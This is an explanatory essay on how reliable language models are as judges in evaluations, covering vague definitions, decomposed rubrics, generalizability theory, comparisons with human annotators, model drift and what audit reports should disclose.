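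Adding more rules can settle such conflicts one at a time, but the rules themselves contain vague words, which is the problem of higher-order vagueness again. Berlin and Swanda gave each definition a level of caution, such as "high" or "moderate", to guide judges in doubtful cases. The models interpreted these levels differently too, because the words don't specify how suspicious of the user a judge should be.

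A long definition also helps only judges that can follow it. GPT-5.4 Nano, the lowest tier of GPT-5.4, disagreed with Opus several times as often as the full GPT-5.4 did. In 93 percent of those disagreements, Nano flagged a conversation that Opus did not, usually because it matched a harmful keyword and ignored the definition's exceptions. Each model judged each conversation only once, so some of the remaining disagreement may be random variation in a model's answers.

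### Splitting a description into parts

An evaluator can also replace one broad predicate with several narrow ones. "Is a good answer to a customer" could become "answers the question", "states the correct price" and "is polite". *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) introduces software that asks a judge about each predicate in a separate call, so that an impression of one quality doesn't influence the verdict on another. Separate verdicts also let researchers measure agreement on each predicate and see which need rewriting.

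Judges can still disagree when the criteria are narrow. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge reports from three AI research tools against 931 criteria written by experienced researchers. The two judges agreed on 78.5 percent of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on about 28 percent of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but only 14 to 15 percent of those about lists or depth of coverage. Both judges ranked the tools in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant only with Claude as the judge.

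*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) splits a policy into narrow questions and combines the answers with ordinary computer code. If a policy requires a chatbot to pass a customer to a person after three complaints, a small model can judge whether each message is a complaint, and the code can count the complaints. Mazza and Levi, who work at the company Plurai, report that this system gave almost the same verdicts on repeated runs, while large reasoning models reversed a substantial share of theirs. Part of the stability may come from turning off reasoning in the small models. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, so the search for a good set of questions includes generating cases where the code is likely to depart from the policy. A stronger model labels these cases, so the code is tested against that model's interpretation of the policy.

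The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Mazza and Levi report higher average accuracy than other methods achieved on four policy tasks. But Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, found that splitting a rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than giving a model the whole rubric. They measured how far the models' scores were from experts' grades on four benchmarks covering essays, biology and harmful requests. An expert's overall grade may reflect how the parts of an essay work together, which separate verdicts can miss. The study did not measure agreement between judges, so splitting may still make judges more consistent.

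### Putting the parts back together

Most users eventually need one overall verdict, and the rule for combining the criteria affects how often judges agree on it. Suppose two judges each have a 95 percent chance of saying yes to each of three criteria, and all their answers are independent. They agree on any one criterion 90.5 percent of the time. If a text must meet all three criteria to pass, they agree on the overall verdict only 75.5 percent of the time, because a single no fails it. If two of the three are enough, they agree 98.6 percent of the time. A description that lists the criteria without saying how to combine them leaves this choice to the judge.

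Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the choice matters. They used datasets in which people had picked the better of two chatbot responses, and had models write lists of principles that might explain those picks. For each pair of responses, a model then voted separately on each principle, choosing A, B or "not applicable". The researchers compared several "executors", their term for ways of using a list to pick a response. One executor was a model that read the whole list and picked a response. Another took the majority of the votes.

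These two executors chose the same response 73 percent of the time. Each picks A about half the time by design, so they would agree about 50 percent of the time by chance, and kappa is roughly 0.47. After the researchers filtered out weak principles and had a model rewrite others more clearly, agreement rose to 78 percent.

The disagreement cannot all be attributed to the combining rule, because the model also read the responses afresh and could consider things that no principle mentions. Applying two rules to the same votes isolates the rule's effect. Majority voting and a rule that follows the most accurate applicable principle agreed 83 percent of the time before the rewriting and 86 percent after it, so the choice of rule alone changed the outcome for about one pair in six or seven.

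The votes also depended on the model. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they favored the same response about 73 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for repeated runs of one model. Rewriting the principles did not significantly improve agreement between models. An evaluator who splits a description therefore has to write down both the parts and the rule for combining them, and test agreement on each.

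### What sharper wording leaves out

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that disagreement is often a sign that a word has several legitimate interpretations, whereas all the methods above treat it as a problem to solve. They use "ambiguity collapse" to mean that a model picks one interpretation and presents the result as the answer, without the debate by which people would normally settle the matter. They count vagueness as a kind of ambiguity. In one of their examples, a school district in Iowa had to remove library books that depict sex acts and used ChatGPT to screen its catalog. The Bible contains passages that arguably qualify, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show that it is a borderline case.

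Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply this argument to He and colleagues' results. In 85 percent of conversations, models disagreed about whether a response serves humanity's benefit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see this as a moral question on which reasonable people differ, and which the rule has left to the model. They argue that rewriting the rule until the disagreement disappears would hide the question, and that agreement among all the models might be even more troubling because it would create the illusion that only one reading is correct.

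They also point out that a detailed rubric can specify which meaning of a term applies but often can't remove its vagueness. The 191 disputes that remained despite Cisco's long definitions support this point.

The main reply relies on a distinction that Paul Röttger and colleagues drew in 2022 between descriptive and prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation collects people's different views, so disagreement is part of the result. Prescriptive annotation requires everyone to apply one specified view. Berlin and Swanda treat their definitions as prescriptive and see most remaining disagreement as evidence of gaps in those definitions. An evaluator can then use one interpretation of "harassment" for a particular count without claiming that others are wrong. Which approach is better depends on the purpose, as it does in the dispute over whether to keep or resolve variation in human labels.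 People's differences are part of what a survey of offensiveness measures, but a filter has to apply the same policy to every user.

This is a good reply when an identifiable person chooses the interpretation and others can examine it. At Cisco, a person approves every change to a definition, but others can't examine the definitions because Berlin and Swanda have not released them. They contain detailed descriptions of harmful behavior. The reply is weaker for He and colleagues' automatic rewriting, in which a program chose each new wording because it produced the least disagreement. Nobody had to decide whether a chatbot should oppose torture or merely avoid condoning it.

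It is also uncertain whether vague slogans and treaty clauses help people with different aims to cooperate, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue. Dong and colleagues tested a related idea with statements from four online discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. In each discussion, participants formed two main opinion groups. Statements with higher DELTA scores were no more likely to win support from both groups. Other factors, such as differences in length, could explain this result, and the researchers had checked their automated scores against people's judgments only for speech policies. The statements were also proposals from the public, which may differ from the carefully negotiated language of a treaty.

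An evaluator who accepts the objection can still use precise wording by writing a separate description for each reasonable interpretation. "Mentions risk" could become "states that something harmful may happen" and "states or implies that something harmful may happen". If 200 of 1,000 annual reports satisfy the first and 450 satisfy the second, readers can see how much the interpretation changes the count, and judges no longer have to choose an interpretation without saying so. The second description is still vague. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a moderation system for such descriptions that applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each text. When the verdicts conflict, the system marks the text as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy.

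## Testing a description before using it to measure

An evaluator can test a description on a few hundred texts before applying it to thousands. The pilot should show how much the verdicts vary with the wording, with the model, and from one call to the next. Testing these one at a time shows that each can matter, but not which matters most or where extra calls would help.

### Splitting the variation in scores

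*Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, deals with all these sources together. Suppose that several models score every text under several wordings, more than once each. The theory treats each score as a sum:

score = μ + t + w + m + tw + tm + wm + twm + e

Here μ is the average of all scores, and t is how far this text lies above or below that average, which is what the evaluator wants to know. The terms w and m are how lenient the wording and the model are in general. The term tm is how much more lenient the model is toward this text than it is in general, and tw is the same for the wording. The terms wm and twm cover combinations of wording and model, and e is the variation between repeated calls plus anything unexplained.

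Statistical software can estimate the variance of each term, written σ²(t), σ²(w) and so on. From these, an evaluator can calculate the error in a text's average score for any number of wordings (W), models (M) and calls (R):

relative error = σ²(tw)/W + σ²(tm)/M + σ²(twm)/(WM) + σ²(e)/(WMR)

absolute error = relative error + σ²(w)/W + σ²(m)/M + σ²(wm)/(WM)

Relative error contains the terms that can change the order of the texts. Absolute error adds general leniency, which moves all the texts up or down together. Each has its own coefficient, which is 1 if there is no error:

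G = σ²(t) / (σ²(t) + relative error)

Φ = σ²(t) / (σ²(t) + absolute error)

The generalizability coefficient (G) suits comparisons between texts. The dependability coefficient (Φ) suits decisions that depend on a text's actual score, such as whether it reaches a pass mark.

### A worked example with simulated data

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) is a tutorial for applied linguists that works through the method with simulated data. Kishore chose the variances and had a computer generate the scores, so the figures illustrate the method but don't describe any real model. In the example, 120 learners of English each write to a professor to ask for more time. Three models rate how appropriate each request is from 0 to 5, five times under each of four prompt wordings, which gives 7,200 ratings.

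| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Texts (t) | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Leniency of wordings (w) | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Leniency of models (m) | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Text and wording (tw) | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Text and model (tm) | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Wording and model (wm) | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Text, wording and model (twm) | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Repeated calls (e) | 0.108 | 6.7% |

For one call to one model with one wording, the relative error is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386, and G is 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74. Most evaluators would check only whether the model gives similar ratings when called again. The ratings look excellent by that check, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93 across the five calls, but repeated calls can't reveal the first three errors because they recur whenever the wording and model stay the same. If we count those three terms as signal instead of error, the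 formula for G also gives 0.93.

| Wordings × models × calls | Calls per text | G | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Asking five times raises G only to 0.78, and more repeats could never raise it above 0.80. Four calls spread over two wordings and two models give 0.88 at a lower cost. Four wordings with a single model do less well because the largest source of error is disagreement between models about particular texts, which only adding models can reduce.

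These projections are imprecise because three models are too few to estimate the variance in models' leniency well. The 95 percent interval for that variance runs from 0.020 to 4.136. Wordings are easier to add than models, and Kishore recommends using six to ten, after two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent.

A single faulty wording can distort an analysis. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried five wordings of the instructions for a multiple-choice test. One didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, so many answers ran on and were cut off. Messing left that wording out, and the differences among the other four accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance in the average result. Including it and marking the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised this to 70 percent.

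### The models as instrument or as sample

The coefficients above treat the three models as a sample of all the models an evaluator might reasonably have used. An evaluator can instead treat these three models as the instrument. Their combined judgment of a text then counts as signal, so σ²(tm)/M moves from the error to the signal, where it is added to σ²(t). With four wordings and one call each, G rises from 0.93 to 0.98 and Φ from 0.90 to 0.96.

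The higher figures reflect a narrower claim, not better verdicts. They describe how well the scores capture how these three models judge a request, while the lower figures describe how well the scores capture how capable models in general would judge it. The narrower claim may be enough for a company that will use the same filter for as long as it measures, but an auditor whose findings other people will check with other models needs the broader one.

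An auditor also has to choose whether to report on only the texts judged or on a wider population of similar texts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. If an auditor judges every conversation from one week, the results have no sampling error for that week, but they do have some as an estimate of the chatbot's behavior in general.

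### A bias that no agreement check caught

Kishore also gave the simulated models a preference for longer requests that the simulated human raters didn't share. The models' average scores still passed the usual comparisons with the human raters. They correlated at 0.88 with the human averages, and the two means differed by 0.01 standard deviations. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.72 between the models and individual human raters, higher than between two human raters.

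Checking whether the models agreed could not reveal their preference for longer requests, because they all had it. The preference raised the scores of the same long requests under every wording and in every call, so it became part of σ²(t) and inflated G. The correlation with people stayed high partly because longer requests were more appropriate on average, as one would expect given that polite explanations take extra words. Comparing the means could not reveal the preference either, because Kishore had shifted the models' scores to match the human mean.

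Kishore found the bias by subtracting the average human score from the average model score for each request and testing whether the difference grew with length. It grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length, or 9.5 words. This test can show a bias that isn't there if models use more of the scale than people do, because the difference then grows with quality, and so with length if longer requests tend to be better. Including the human score in the regression guards against this. Evaluators also have to suspect a bias before they can test for it, and a test for length won't find a bias toward formulaic politeness.

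In real models, the size of this bias may depend on what they are asked. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no correlation between response length and preference in any of 21 models, but only under one set of instructions for choosing the better response. The paper warns against assuming the same for other instructions, and it didn't test whether models favored length more than people did, which is the comparison that matters here. Contreras's judges, which rated verbosity largely by word count, relied on length more than people did.

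### Where the variation lies in real data

Real essays show a source of error that the tutorial leaves out. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), 30 students of Chinese each wrote two stories and two emails. Two trained people and seven AI models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts. With two raters and two tasks of each type, G is 0.81 for people and 0.71 for the models.

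Much of the error came from differences between the tasks. For a single AI rater and a single email, the coefficient is 0.65 if the claim concerns only that email task, but 0.29 if it concerns how well the student writes emails. Students who did well on one email often did worse on the other. This matters to anyone who judges a chatbot or a company from a handful of texts, because judging those texts carefully can't make up for having too few. Kishore's learners wrote only one request each, so the simulation couldn't measure variation between tasks. Song and colleagues couldn't separate variation due to wording from variation between repeated calls, since each model scored the essays under one set of instructions, and their models are now old.

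When three models judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, Messing found that general differences between the judges accounted for the largest share of the variance, 43.8 percent. Disagreements about particular responses accounted for 16.7 percent, and the general effect of wording for less than 0.5 percent. In Kishore's simulation, however, leniency mattered less than disagreement about particular texts.

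This contrast is smaller than it seems because the percentages are shares of different totals. Kishore divides up the variance of a single rating, while Messing divides up the variance of an average over all the responses, in which differences between individual responses largely cancel out. If Kishore's 120 requests were averaged under one wording and one model, leniency would account for about 92 percent of the variance of that average.

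Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate teaching from transcripts of mathematics lessons in American elementary schools. They compared the ratings with estimates of how much each teacher's students learned that year, and analyzed variation in the squared gap between the two rather than in the ratings themselves. The choice of model accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in this error and the choice of prompt for 2 percent. Combinations that involved the particular transcript accounted for much larger shares, such as 19 percent for the combination of model, rating question and transcript. No model was reliably better than the others, so an evaluator could not have fixed the problem by switching models.

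The models' ratings resembled one another more than they resembled those of trained observers. Counting only the cases on which three models agreed often weakened the link between their ratings and student learning. A study of the scores alone could not have shown this. But the learning estimates are noisy and cover a whole year, while a transcript covers part of one lesson, so a model could describe a lesson accurately and still predict little about learning over the year. The study is therefore better evidence that the models judge teaching by similar standards than that they misread the transcripts.

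### Matching the test to the use

How good the verdicts need to be depends on what they are for, since an error that ruins one use may be harmless in another.

| Use | Errors that do little harm | Errors that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a share | Mistakes in both directions that cancel out | General strictness or leniency |
| Ranking systems | Equal strictness towards every system | Greater strictness towards one system |
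| Deciding single cases | Errors far from the cut-off | Any error near the cut-off |
| Tracking change over time | A bias that stays constant | A change in the judge, or in a feature of the texts that sways it |

When estimating a share or an average, collecting more texts reduces the error from the chance selection of texts, but not the uncertainty about the judge's leniency. In Kishore's simulation, with one wording and one model, the selection of texts contributes a standard error of about 0.11 points to the average score at 120 requests. At 12,000 requests this falls to 0.01, but the uncertainty about leniency stays at 0.37 points. An interval that allows only for the selection of texts therefore narrows around the wrong value. In Messing's study of 4,676 comparisons between chatbots, such intervals, when based on 2,000 comparisons, contained the average result of all the judges and wordings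 only 78 percent of the time, instead of the intended 95 percent. Better estimates need several judges or a correction based on human labels.

Before ranking systems, the evaluator should test the judge separately on each system's texts. A ranking also needs enough texts from each system, as the students' emails showed. Even then, the order of systems with similar scores may remain uncertain. Messing reanalyzed a leaderboard of 17 models that carry out computer tasks. The published intervals accounted only for variation between repeated runs, and they separated 4 of the 16 adjacent pairs. After Messing accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the models, no pair was clearly separated.

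Decisions about single cases are the most demanding. Suppose the pass mark in Kishore's example is 3 and a request should score 3.4. One call has a standard error of 0.72 points, so the request fails about 29 percent of the time. Averaging over four wordings and three models lowers the standard error to 0.34, but the request still fails about 12 percent of the time. An evaluator could have a person review every score within half a point of the mark. For the real verdicts in Messing's comparisons, combining three judges and five wordings raised agreement with individual people's votes from 67.0 to 72.5 percent when the judges rated responses separately, but only from 68.3 to 69.6 percent when the judges compared responses directly.

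### When the model changes

Tracking change requires a judge that stays the same, which is hard to guarantee when another company runs the model. Providers sometimes update models without notice, and two providers can serve the same model with different settings. *Reliability without Validity* made all its measurements within five weeks and says it could not assess such silent changes. Even when a provider announces a new version, what changed may be unclear. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) studies successive releases of one company's models as judges and notes that a series of releases is not a controlled experiment.

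Judging a fixed set of texts again can reveal the drift. Suppose an auditor uses a model to measure how many of a company's paragraphs mention risk, and the share rises from 30 percent in January to 36 percent in June. In June the auditor also has the model judge 500 of the January paragraphs again. The model classified 150 of them as mentioning risk in January, but now it classifies 175 that way, or 35 percent, so five of the six points seem to come from a change in the model. The fixed set should include borderline texts, because a slightly more lenient model will still judge the clear ones the same way.

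If the auditor has to replace the model, the old and new models should judge the same texts for a while so that the two series can be joined. This is impossible once the provider has withdrawn the old model. Kishore therefore advises researchers to archive the raw outputs and to prefer models with public weights, which anyone can run again later. Even if the model stays the same, the results can mislead if the texts change. If the June paragraphs are longer and the model is more likely to decide that longer texts fit the description, the share will rise even though the companies mention no more risks than before.

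### Comparing the model with people

The pilot also needs human verdicts. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether the model represents a group of people about as well as a member of that group does. They recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 texts. The usual approach, comparing the model with the majority vote of several people, leaves it unclear how much agreement is enough.

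The test leaves out each person in turn. For every text, it measures how well the model's verdict matches the remaining people's, and how well the absent person's does. Let ρ(model) be the share of texts on which the model matches at least as well as the person, and ρ(person) the share on which the person matches at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model "wins" against this person if a *t*-test shows that

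ρ(person) − ρ(model) < ε

where ε is an allowance for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. After a correction for running several tests, the model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

In an invented example for "mentions risk", three people and a model judge 100 paragraphs. When the first person is left out, the model matches the other two people better on 9 paragraphs, the first person matches them better on 12, and 79 are ties. ρ(model) is 0.88 and ρ(person) is 0.91, a difference of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.046. With ε at 0.15, the difference is 2.6 standard errors below the allowance, so the model wins even though the person did slightly better. With ε at 0.1, the difference is only 1.5 standard errors below, and the model doesn't win. The choice of ε can therefore decide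 the result, so evaluators should fix it in advance.

When three people give yes-or-no verdicts, many of the disputed texts also have no effect on the test's result. If the two remaining people disagree, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so the text is always a tie.

Descriptions that fit few texts cause a worse problem. Suppose that all three people find a mention of risk in the same 4 of 100 paragraphs, and that each also finds one that the others don't. A model that answers no every time loses to each person on 4 paragraphs and beats them on 1. The difference is again 0.03, but the standard error is only 0.022, so the model wins against all three people and passes, even with ε at 0.1. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for uneven labels, and an evaluator should use it or look separately at the paragraphs that people marked yes.

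In the paper's own experiments with models from 2024, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets with at least one prompting method. Success depended on the quality being judged. For images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about color but struggled with those about shape.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to collections in which different people labeled different texts. It repeatedly draws a panel of human verdicts for each text, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. About 100 texts are often enough for the test, and models passed in about half of the cases tested. The choice of agreement measure matters here too. For the model that always says no, replacing one of the three people lowers percent agreement only from 98 to 96 but lowers Fleiss' kappa from 0.79 to 0.38.

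*Reliability without Validity* proposes a minimum protocol of five steps for models that choose between two responses:

1. Report a chance-corrected coefficient beside percent agreement.
2. Show each pair in both orders and measure the preference for one position.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at a temperature of zero, with stored answers turned off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
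5. If the model repeats itself more than 95 percent of the time, check that its share of first-position choices is within 10 points of one half.

The last step is included because two models failed it. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for repeating its own verdicts, but its choices between positions were 19 points from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and was 12.5 points from even. The fourth step is included because results carried over poorly between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 models on one benchmark and near the bottom on another.

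The evidence for the first step is weaker than the paper suggests. Percent agreement on one benchmark was about 39 points higher than Cohen's kappa, a gap the paper attributes to chance agreement. But with three equally common answers, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, not the 0.48 the paper reports. Most of the gap probably arises because the percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Percent agreement and kappa should be calculated on the same texts.

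The protocol is easy to run and would help identify some bad judges, but it doesn't vary the wording or use the evaluator's own texts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) presents a free software library that tests judges with paraphrases and small format changes. It found no combination of model and settings that was reliable in every test, so a judge that did well elsewhere still needs a pilot test.

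### A pilot for "mentions risk"

All the numbers in this pilot are invented. An auditor wants to know what share of the paragraphs in annual reports mention risk, and tests a broad version ("states or implies that something harmful may happen") and a narrow one ("states that something harmful may happen"). Three models judge 200 paragraphs with each version, under four wordings and twice each. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0 gives these variances:

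| Source of variation | States or implies | States |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 0.120 | 0.100 |
| Leniency of wordings and models | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Text and wording | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Text and model | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| Text, wording and model | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Repeated calls | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Share of yes verdicts | 28% | 15% |
| G, one wording and one model | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| G, one wording and three models | 0.80 | 0.90 |

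The models disagree much more about particular paragraphs under the broad version, and differences in leniency also matter more. With one wording and one model, these differences alone give the estimated share a standard error of √0.008, or about 9 percentage points, for the broad version and about 4.5 points for the narrow one. Collecting more paragraphs doesn't reduce this error. Neither version is good enough for a precise count without more models or human labels.

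If investors care about implied risks, the auditor should keep the broad version and read the paragraphs on which the models disagree. If most of them concern contracts about to expire, the auditor can add a rule, for instance that an expiring contract counts only if the paragraph also shows that the company depends on it. The auditor should then test the revised version on new paragraphs, because a rule written to settle the old ones will do well on them.

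Generalizability theory was designed for scores on a scale with equal intervals, so it is only approximate for yes-or-no verdicts. An auditor could check the pattern with generalized linear mixed models, which are designed for such verdicts and which NIST recommends for benchmark results.

Finally, three analysts who haven't seen the models' verdicts label a new sample. If it contains 100 paragraphs that the models flagged and 100 that they didn't, there are enough of each to study the errors. The auditor then has to weight the two groups by how common they are in the full collection when estimating the share of all paragraphs that fit the description.

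### A pilot for "is more formal"

Agreement on comparisons depends on the choice of pairs, so the auditor collects 100 pairs in which one text is more formal in every respect and 100 in which the features conflict, as they did in the two refusals. The models see every pair in both orders and may answer "no clear difference". The results, again invented, are:

| | No conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
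| Same verdict in both orders | 97% | 74% |
| Two models agree | 96% | 66% |
| Two people agree | 95% | 68% |

Two models will agree on 93 percent of pairs if vocabulary and spelling conflict in 10 percent of the real collection, and on 81 percent if they conflict in half of it. People disagree about the conflicting pairs as often as the models do, so better models may not help, but a rule for weighing vocabulary against spelling probably would.

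The auditor also checks for a bias towards longer texts. Suppose the models pick the longer text in 64 percent of the pairs and people do so in 55 percent of the same pairs. Then if one chatbot writes longer replies than another, the models will tend to overstate how formal the longer replies are. The auditor can compare replies of similar length or correct the result with human verdicts for both chatbots.

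### What a report should disclose

Readers can check a published figure only if they know how the auditor produced it. An audit report should give the exact description and instructions, including any rulings on borderline cases, and the other wordings and models the auditor tried. It should name the version of each model, the company that ran it, the dates and the settings. It should report each judge's yes rate, the counts of agreements and disagreements, and an agreement coefficient, and state whether the coefficient treats the models as the instrument or as a sample. It should also describe how the auditor chose the texts that people labeled, who those people were, and which biases the auditor tested for.

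A reader would learn more about what "mentions risk" meant in practice from ten paragraphs that the judges disagreed on than from a kappa of 0.7. If the texts are confidential, the auditor can describe the typical disagreements or write similar examples.

Researchers have begun to standardize such reports. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for designing and reporting evaluations that use models as judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist whose first item is whether the model was used to judge other models' outputs or to label texts from elsewhere.

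Official guidance covers part of this. In January 2026, NIST published a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests and asked for comments. The draft covers the steps from defining objectives to reporting results, according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The most specific advice on judges is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom.

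| Item | The network's advice |
|---|---|
| Precise definition of what is measured | Evaluators should provide it |
| Comparison of the judge with people on a representative sample | Evaluators should do this |
| Model version, provider, prompts and settings | Evaluators should record them |
| Uncertainty of the results | Evaluators should report it |
| The judge's individual outputs | Evaluators should keep them |
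| Several judges or rubrics, and agreement between them | Evaluators may consider this |
| Texts on which judges disagreed | No advice |

The gaps matter for descriptions like the ones in these pilots. Keeping the judge's outputs allows a later investigation, but readers can't examine them unless the evaluator publishes them. The network also treats agreement between judges as optional, although Messing's results suggest that a single judge can be the largest source of error. The document mainly covers tests of what models can do and expressly excludes tests of how they tend to behave, where auditors often rely on descriptions such as "conceals an error from the user".

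European rules are more general. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluator could hardly demonstrate reproducibility without recording the judge's version and instructions. But a result that is reproducible with one model and one wording can still change with the next model.
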